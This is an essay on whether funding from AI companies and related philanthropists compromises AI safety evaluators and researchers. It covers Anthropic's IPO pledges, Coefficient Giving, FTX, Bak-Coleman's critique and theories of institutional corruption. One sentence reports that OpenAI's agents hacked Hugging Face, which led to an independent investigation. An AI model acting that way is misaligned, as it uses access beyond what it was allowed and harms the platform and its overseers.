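A hypothetical evaluator tests AI models on a budget of $10 million a year, $8 million of which comes from one foundation whose assets include shares in an AI company. It employs 25 people, each costing $400,000 in salary, computing and office space. If the foundation halves its grant, the evaluator loses $4 million and ten people lose their jobs unless another donor replaces the money. The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the smaller funders in the bulletin, gave about $3 million to the entire field in 2025.

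The director can do this arithmetic without any hint from the foundation, and she may think about it when deciding how bluntly to word a report on the company whose shares the foundation holds. This is dependence even if the people who run the foundation never threaten anything and would be horrified by the idea.

But the example contains no deviation. To find one, we would need a danger that the evaluator missed or played down, and some reason to think it would have reported the danger if the money had come from elsewhere. The foundation might also halve the grant because its shares in the company had fallen, and the evaluator would then lose staff. This is a strange way to pay for oversight, but it wouldn't make the remaining reports more favorable to the company.

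Safety groups lost a big funder in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed amid fraud. Non-profits had counted on grants from its philanthropic arm, the Future Fund. FTX, too, owned part of Anthropic. It had invested $500 million, and its stake was later sold for $884 million to help repay its customers. The collapse showed how vulnerable the grantees were to losing a funder, but it is not evidence that FTX's money had changed what they wrote.

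### The money coming from Anthropic

Anthropic's founders and staff may soon matter more than Moskovitz and Tuna. The seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, which Anthropic set on 18 November 2026, the day before trading began. At the closing price on 23 November, they were worth about $118 billion. The pledges are not legally binding, and the founders may have to wait up to a year before selling most of their shares.

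Employees have pledged perhaps another $23 billion in shares, which the company will match with about $53 billion. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their stock until spring 2027. Anthropic has also put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund.

Much of this may have nothing to do with AI safety. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, describes non-profits in global health and animal welfare that hope for a share. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives the effect of AI on workers as an example of what the fund might address. But even a small part of the money would transform the safety field. If the founders gave the field 1 percent of the $112 billion each year, that would be $1.1 billion, roughly what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026.

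Unlike the personal pledges, the fund remains under Anthropic's control. The company owns it outright, and its board decides whether to add shares as the company grows. Anthropic has not yet published full governance rules for the fund. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, but that announcement did not rule out grants to organisations that assess Anthropic.

Karnofsky, who led the February 2026 revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, raised a related problem. The policy, which sets the company's rules for managing the risks of its models, recommends outside review of companies' safety claims by bodies with no financial interest in Anthropic. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes him as saying that employees who move in AI safety circles "could be a major source of donations" for potential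 reviewers. An evaluator given Anthropic shares would presumably have a financial interest in the company until it sold them. A cash gift from the same employee might not create such an interest, but the evaluator would have just as much reason to keep the donor happy.

### Who gets funded

These donors can change the field without pressuring anyone. People who worried about AI took jobs at Anthropic, and the company's success made them rich. They will probably give to groups they know and consider sensible, including some that assess Anthropic. A group that wants Anthropic to improve its safety tests will seem sensible to more of them than a group that wants it to stop building frontier models. After a few years, the first group might have fifty staff and the second five, even though everyone involved acted sincerely. This selection effect resembles the way companies can skew an academic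 field by funding only the scientists whose methods suit them.

Transformer predicts that money will go to research on making models behave as intended, pragmatic governance proposals, and evaluations that feed into Anthropic's policy. It doubts that much will reach PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests.

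A refusal is weak evidence of that motive, since Coefficient turns down many applicants and may think that protests don't work. By late 2024 it had also stopped funding several kinds of safety work and was declining most research on the abstract theory of intelligent agents, according to *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*. Anthropic would not obviously gain from that last decision. Groups that want firm limits have another funder, Jaan Tallinn, who pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. His priorities include speed limits for AI development, off-switches and committees with a veto, but his fund expects to give about 3 percent of what Coefficient will.

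The theory predicts that as Anthropic money arrives, groups that call for binding limits on AI companies will grow more slowly than the rest of the field. Evaluators that avoid industry wealth should also fall behind those that accept it, unless governments or other donors make up the difference. Slower growth alone would not confirm the theory, because donors may also favour groups that do better work. The theory would look wrong if most of the field's money came from outside the industry and evaluators' findings led to real restrictions on Anthropic. Relations between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it are currently strained, and *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an "acrimonious split", but most of the money has yet to arrive.

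Coefficient admits to part of the problem. In its October 2025 appeal for more funders, it acknowledged holding a "concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy and asked others to correct its blind spots. For example, it said it had been slow to see that better AI models were making technical safety research more valuable, while a smaller fund had moved sooner. It also reported that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money from any one source, and it has sometimes offered to match other donors' gifts to help them achieve this.

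Coefficient Giving's recruitment of other funders counts in its favour, because a funder that wanted to keep the field dependent on it would have no reason to recruit competitors. But Coefficient also offers to design portfolios of grants for new donors, and already advises more than 20 of them. A grantee could then have five funders that all rely on the same advice. As Transformer notes, new donors will correct blind spots only if they don't leave the decisions to Coefficient.

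### Whether evaluators are independent

The charge matters most for evaluators, because governments and the public may have to take their word that a model is safe. In November 2026, Joe Bak-Coleman, first author of the study of undisclosed ties in social media research, published *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, an essay about the AI Evaluator Forum. The Forum is a group of twelve research organisations that wants AI companies to let in "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work within the company. Its open letter says that these evaluators must be "meaningfully independent".

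Bak-Coleman traced the links between these organisations, the AI companies and the charities that fund AI safety. He repeatedly found that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that the charities help start evaluators, and that staff move among all three. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, has advised OpenAI, worked at the Georgetown centre and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. A board member of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was also a founding adviser to the evaluator Transluce.

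Bak-Coleman judges such ties by a test from METR's conflict-of-interest policy: whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". He asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell and that a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid the inspectors. Most people would trust those inspectors less. But METR wrote its test for the staff working on a particular assessment, and Bak-Coleman applies it to an entire network of funders and former employers. A job at OpenAI some years ago is a much weaker tie than a current grant, and people also learn to test an AI company's models by working there.

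The comparison with oil also depends on the charity wanting what the companies want. Moskovitz has publicly asked Anthropic to slow down, and an oil investor would be unlikely to pay for inspectors and call for less drilling. Bak-Coleman expects replies of this kind, including that donors have given their stakes away and that former employees have sold their shares. He answers that structure matters more than intentions, and that people must be able to see an evaluator as independent. This fits Lessig's definition, which counts a loss of trust as harm if the institution needs trust to do its job. But Bak-Coleman did not measure trust, and he gives no example of an evaluation that was too favourable. His essay provides good evidence of close ties and a plausible argument that they will reduce public confidence in evaluators.

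METR has gone further than most to protect its independence. It told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It said it has usually been stricter in practice and has turned down donations to stay impartial. But its stated rule still allows donations from an ordinary Anthropic engineer who has no dealings with METR, or from a foundation that holds AI shares. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and is receiving $68 million from Coefficient over three years, accepts money from large AI companies. When Transformer asked in March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from those companies' employees.

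Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Coefficient's grantee Redwood, helped to run an independent investigation after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Coefficient Giving cites this among Redwood's achievements in explaining its new grant, which shows that a grantee can investigate a leading AI company without losing its funder. An investigation of Anthropic would be a harder test, because Coefficient's main donors once held shares in it. Transformer, which tells its readers that Coefficient is its primary funder, still printed Elmore's accusation and questioned whether donors should follow Coefficient's advice. One article proves little, but it is what we would hope to see from a dependent institution that still does its job.

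### Money for alarm and regulation

Other critics have the opposite worry, that philanthropists pay people to exaggerate the dangers of AI and press for regulation. Bak-Coleman has some sympathy with this view too, since he dismisses predictions that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims" and objects to the effective altruist money behind many evaluators.

The money reaches people who make or influence policy. Coefficient has supported courses that trained more than 4,500 people, including staff now at the United Nations and the UK's AI Security Institute. MATS, a research training programme it funds, reports that 80 percent of its former students work in AI safety and security, some of them in the US government. Coefficient also recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its policy work in Washington.

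Whether any of this is a deviation depends on how dangerous AI is. Officials who know about the risk of catastrophe do their jobs better if that risk is serious, but the grants have directed their attention to the wrong problem if it is negligible. The people who take these courses probably worried about AI before they applied, so we cannot infer from the numbers how many people the money persuaded. The grants do affect how many people with this worry have the training and salary to act on it.

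Coefficient says openly that the source of a group's money affects its political influence, and that groups on the right benefit from funders who are recognisably on the right, and groups in Europe from European ones. Probably more than 20 institutes outside the United States avoided Coefficient's money in 2024 so as not to seem under American influence. Finding each group a suitable donor makes it less dependent on Good Ventures, but it could also make a campaign look more varied than it is if one adviser has introduced most of the donors.

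Both suspicions apply to Anthropic's political spending. In 2026 the company gave $40 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. In explaining the donation, Anthropic also called for tighter export controls on advanced chips and for action against "distillation attacks", in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Both measures would help Anthropic's business by holding back its Chinese competitors, even though campaigning for regulation of one's own industry looks like the reverse of corporate capture. The company may also sincerely believe that the measures make the world safer, and we cannot tell from the donation alone which reason motivated it.

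## Objections to the charge of corruption, and what would decide the dispute

Sceptics argue that the charge of institutional corruption would often fail even with a complete count of the ties between AI researchers and their funders. Boatright and Flynn (2016), in *The Poverty of "Corruption"*, make the fullest case against the term. One is a political scientist who supports campaign finance reform and the other a philosopher who doubts it, but they agree that Lessig's use of "corruption" confuses the debate. They write mainly about American politics, but several of their objections are stronger when applied to AI.

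### What an AI laboratory is for

Boatright and Flynn think people disagree so deeply about the purposes of public institutions that a charge of institutional corruption usually amounts to accusing others of having the wrong idea of the common good. They dispute even Lessig's best example, James Madison's statement in the Federalist Papers that the House should depend on "the people alone". They say Madison meant that the House should not depend on the state legislatures, and that he was not thinking of campaign donors.

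The proper dependence of a university AI laboratory or a safety non-profit is more debatable than that of Congress. The laboratory might reasonably serve students, taxpayers, industry or science. Lessig Wiki's *Institutional Corruption* concedes that Lessig's definition may work well only where nobody can seriously contest an institution's purpose, and that Thompson's may be better elsewhere.

The best reply is that universities do have a purpose that few people would deny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on corruption describes that purpose as discovering knowledge and passing it on. This is enough to condemn a laboratory that buries a result because its sponsor dislikes it. But it doesn't determine which questions the laboratory should study, and the best evidence of a deviation, which comes from research on social media, concerns the choice of topics. Studies of why people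 share false headlines and studies of harm from a platform's design both produce knowledge, so a critic who objects to the balance between them needs a fuller account of what researchers owe the public.

Thompson (2018), in *Theories of Institutional Corruption*, avoids some of this difficulty by looking at procedures, since people who disagree about an institution's purposes can often agree on how it should make decisions. He asks whether the institution gains something it needs for its work, whether the giver gets special access in return, and whether the arrangement tends to subvert legitimate procedures, whatever anyone's motives. Suppose a company gives a university laboratory free computing time and gets a seat on the panel that chooses the laboratory's projects. The laboratory gains something useful, the company gains access, and the arrangement tends to bypass the normal way of choosing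 research. Without the seat, the gift would probably not count as corruption under Thompson's test. Someone still has to decide which procedures are legitimate, and Thompson accepts that institutions draw this line by making rules.

Newhouse (2014), in *Institutional Corruption*, argues for a much narrower theory in which only fiduciaries can be institutionally corrupt. A fiduciary, such as the trustee of a pension fund, controls something that belongs to someone else and must use it solely for that person's purposes. Congress qualifies because it exercises the people's authority. Newhouse puts think tanks that hide their sponsors in a separate category, "Frauds", because they deceive the public but have no duty to pursue anyone else's goals.

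On this view, an AI evaluator that publishes reports on its own initiative owes the public honesty, but not the undivided loyalty of a trustee. If a law let the evaluator decide whether a company could release a model, the evaluator would exercise public authority, and Newhouse's theory would apply to it. She accepts that other bodies might also be fiduciaries, but wants critics to argue for this rather than assume it.

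Gowder (2014), in *Institutional Corruption and the Rule of Law*, distinguishes two ideas that are both called "corruption". One is taint, in which an outside influence warps someone's character, as heroin does an addict's, and the right response is treatment. The other is disloyalty, in which someone trades away power that another person entrusted to her, as when a tax collector ignores a fraud in return for her son's admission to Yale. Gowder classes Lessig's theory as one of taint and adds a theory of disloyalty, under which an institution is corrupt if its norms let officials trade entrusted power as though they owned it.

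Gowder doesn't consider lawmakers corrupt when they use briefing papers written by lobbyists, because the lawmakers still use their power for the public and owe the lobbyists nothing. The same reasoning would apply to a congressional aide who relies on a think-tank report that OpenAI paid for, even if the report is slanted. It would not apply to a government agency whose customs let officials soften AI rules in return for jobs at AI companies.

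Under Newhouse's and Gowder's accounts, therefore, most of the funding that critics of AI research complain about would not count as corruption, though it may be open to other objections. Thompson's test is more useful for universities because an arrangement can fail it even if no one has broken a trust.

### Influence that nobody planned

Lessig's 2013 definition covers only influence that someone uses to divert an institution from its purpose. Some AI funding fits, such as OpenAI's grants for policy projects that start from the company's own ideas. But suppose an evaluator's staff become gentler towards Anthropic because they have friends there and hope for donations, while the donors want only honest reports. The evaluator has drifted from its purpose without anyone using influence to make it drift, so a sceptic can fairly say that this case falls outside Lessig's definition.

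Lessig treats dependence corruption as one variety of institutional corruption, which he defines as involving strategic influence. Dependence corruption should therefore involve strategy too. Yet an institution can come to depend on the wrong source of support without anyone planning it, and this seems to be dependence corruption. Either unplanned dependence is not corruption, or strategy is not essential to institutional corruption.

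Lessig may have come to prefer the second answer. He co-wrote *Institutional Corruption Revisited* (Amit, Koralnik and colleagues, 2017), whose abstract says that people typically view institutional corruption as legal and systemic, and doesn't mention strategy. Thompson's test never required strategy. Dropping that requirement seems sensible, since an evaluator that plays down a danger does the same harm whether or not anyone wanted it to. But the critic must still say what the evaluator ought to depend on instead, which reopens the dispute about purpose.

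The philosopher Seumas Miller offers another way to treat unplanned drift. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, governments cut courts' funding so gradually that judgments get worse over decades without anyone noticing. Miller calls this corrosion, which may become corruption once the people responsible know about it, could repair it and choose not to. By this standard, any drift in AI safety is becoming harder to excuse, because Coefficient Giving has acknowledged its concentrated share of the funding and Bak-Coleman has published the evaluators' ties. But Coefficient is also recruiting other funders, which is roughly what that standard requires.

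### Funders who choose people who already agree

Thompson points out that most campaign contributors give to politicians who already support their positions, and AI funders probably behave the same way. A grantee whose report pleases the funder might well have written it without the grant. This is a good defence of the individual researcher. Senator Mitch McConnell once used a similar defence for the whole of Congress, asking, "How can there be corruption if no one is corrupt?" Boatright and Flynn think he had a point, because an institution cannot depart from its purpose unless some person causes it to.

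The best answer is the industrial selection that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe. *Experimentation by industrial selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) uses the history of medicine and a formal model to show that this selection can bias a community of honest scientists if they use different methods and the community rewards merit, both of which are normal in a healthy field.

For example, suppose 100 researchers test AI products and each publishes one paper per year. Half use a method that finds harm in 60 percent of papers, and the other half use one that finds harm in 20 percent. Together they report harm in 40 of 100 papers. A company then funds everyone in the second group, and they double their output. The field now publishes 150 papers, of which 50 report harm, so the share reporting harm has fallen from 40 to 33 percent.

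Funding may therefore have corrupted the field even if every researcher in it is honest. But the example doesn't show that the field has become less accurate. If the second method is better, the company has improved the literature, even if it chose the method for selfish reasons. Similarly, a foundation that backs researchers who expect AI to cause a catastrophe distorts the field only if the work it funds is worse than the work it crowds out, which we can't determine from a list of grants.

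It's also unclear whether a field is an institution, since it has no charter or governing body. The journals, conferences and universities within it do have rules and people in charge, so a critic makes a stronger case by naming the one that failed, such as a journal that let editors handle papers by their own recent co-authors.

### What the money makes possible

Supporters of company funding point to what research would lose without it. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023) cites research by Gulbrandsen and Smeby, who found that industry-funded academics publish more and that their funding lets them study more novel and interesting topics. They may publish more partly because companies choose academics who are already productive. Money that widens one professor's range can also narrow the field if it draws many professors towards the same new topics.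 Even so, the finding counts against the view that company money only restricts research.

Aitken and colleagues also surveyed 100 papers from EMNLP 2022, a leading conference on language processing, and found that 87 used at least one pre-trained model, a model already trained on a large body of data. Companies had produced nearly all such models. According to an estimate they cite, training one with 11 billion parameters, a modest size even in 2023, cost well over $1.3 million. Most university groups could not have paid for this, and much of the research would have been impossible without the companies' models. Aitken and colleagues say that this reliance does not prove capture, which would require evidence of intent or some way of knowing what researchers would have done otherwise.

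The benefits don't refute the charge of corruption, however. Thompson says that institutional corruption typically benefits an institution while undermining it, which is why honest people go along with it. The benefits are relevant to whether anyone should stop the funding, and here the sceptics have a strong case, because a slightly biased evaluator that finds some dangers may be much better than no evaluator. But other funding is usually possible. Thompson points out that drug research needs funding, but that the money does not have to come directly from drug companies. Defenders of AI funding therefore need to show that the work would end if the current funder left, not just that it is expensive.

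### A charge that fits every funder

Governments also care about what AI researchers find. They buy AI for their armed forces, compete with other countries to develop it, and may not welcome evidence that their policies have failed. Critics of companies recognise this. Meredith Whittaker, for example, has compared technology companies' tactics with those of the US military, as Aitken and colleagues note. If all funding corrupts, a researcher can't use the charge of corruption to decide whose money to refuse. Boatright and Flynn warn that people who hear the charge too often will stop listening.

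Critics of the charge also worry that it ends arguments that should continue. Calling someone corrupt suggests that we should take nothing they say at face value. In the AI debate, people can dismiss warnings of catastrophe because effective altruists paid for them, or doubts about regulation because the doubters founded AI companies, but neither reason shows whether the warnings or doubts are correct. The doctors in Kesselheim's study arguably made this mistake when they lost confidence in excellent drug research because a company had funded it.

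Boatright and Flynn find a related problem with counting lost trust as harm. If every loss of trust harmed an institution, its critics would damage it by accusing it, so they must think that some distrust of it is healthy.

The reply is that it is reasonable to ask who paid for work we cannot check ourselves, and to give the funding more weight the less we can check. Anyone with the training can check a mathematical proof, so its author's funding hardly matters. Outsiders cannot repeat an evaluator's tests on an unreleased model, so they have to rely on the evaluator's judgement. Published research often falls in between. In the EMNLP sample, 94 percent of the papers with only academic authors released their code or data, compared with 75 percent of those with an author at a company.

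The charge also fits some funders better than others. A government that buys AI from several companies has some stake in a safety report on one of them, but much less than the company itself.

### Evidence that would settle it

The two sides mostly agree that the financial ties exist, but disagree about whether money changes researchers' conclusions, whether funders' choices make a field less accurate, and how much of the work would exist without the funding. Better studies could answer much of this.

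One approach is to compare company-funded reports with independent ones that used similar methods to study the same question, such as whether a particular model helps people to make biological weapons. Reviewers who do not know the funder would judge whether each report's conclusions fit its results. If the conclusions of the company-funded reports were consistently milder than their results justified, that would be good evidence of a deviation. If the two sets differed only before researchers matched them by method, selection would be the more likely explanation. Matching cannot rule out every hidden difference, because a company may also choose temperamentally optimistic researchers.

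A better way to deal with this problem is to follow the same groups before and after a funder leaves for reasons unrelated to their work. The collapse of FTX in November 2022 is a nearly ideal case because it had nothing to do with what the grantees wrote. A researcher could compare changes in the grantees' work with changes at similar groups that never had FTX money. The comparison is essential because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, which affected nearly everyone in the field.

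Suppose the share of papers critical of Anthropic, in which FTX held a stake, rose from 10 to 20 percent among former FTX grantees and from 10 to 15 percent among other groups. The estimated effect of losing FTX's money would be the difference between the two increases, five percentage points. A study making this comparison would miss groups that closed, and it could find no change because the surviving grantees moved to a funder with similar views.

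A lottery would give the clearest answer. The funder would list every applicant it considers good enough, mark those it would normally choose, and draw the winners at random from the whole list. Since only chance separates winners from losers, a difference in their later conclusions would show the effect of the money. Comparing the marked and unmarked losers would show what kind of researcher the funder prefers, and the losers' later work would show how much research happens without the grant.

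Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose funding raised the share of groups reaching favourable conclusions from 40 to 60 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 percent significance level, researchers would need about 97 lottery winners and 97 losers. OpenAI's 14 policy grants would be far too few, so several funders would have to take part. A lottery for one-year grants would also miss any effect that takes years of dependence to develop.

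No experiment can establish the purpose of a laboratory or evaluator, but the institution can narrow the dispute by stating in advance whom it serves, who chooses its projects and which results it will publish even if a funder objects. Critics could then judge it against that statement.

### Disclosure, pooled funds and public money

Disclosing funding prevents misplaced trust, because readers can allow for a tie they know about. But it doesn't reduce the researcher's dependence on the next grant or the funder's freedom to choose whom to support. Newhouse considers disclosure adequate for ordinary businesses, but a fiduciary with a conflict of interest needs the explicit consent of those it serves. An evaluator with legal power over model releases would therefore have to do more than list its donors. Thompson reports that transparency alone can be counterproductive in developed democracies.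 Research on developing countries suggests that the benefits of transparency may take a long time to appear, and that it works best when people can tell which officials are responsible.

A pooled fund that hides donors from recipients removes a different influence, since a researcher can't try to please a donor she can't identify. The people who run the fund still choose the recipients, so the selection effect remains. Concealment also requires many donors, because grantees can guess where their money came from if one foundation supplies more than half of the field's funding, as Coefficient probably does in AI safety. And no fund can hide which company owns the model an evaluator is testing, and the evaluator still depends on that company for access.

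Public funding would make researchers less dependent on companies and wealthy donors and more dependent on governments. The funding would have to be large to make much difference. Aitken and colleagues cite a finding that in 2021 Google spent more on its subsidiary DeepMind than the US government spent on all non-military AI.

Public money can also strengthen the selection effect. Holman and Bruner found that independent funding makes the bias worse unless it comes with further restrictions. Suppose a public agency gives grants to the 50 researchers who publish most in the invented field of 100. These are the researchers the company already funds, and each now publishes a third paper. Harm is then reported in 60 of the field's 200 papers, or 30 percent, which is lower than before the grants. The agency could avoid this by dividing its grants equally between the two methods, or by reserving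 them for researchers who take no company money.
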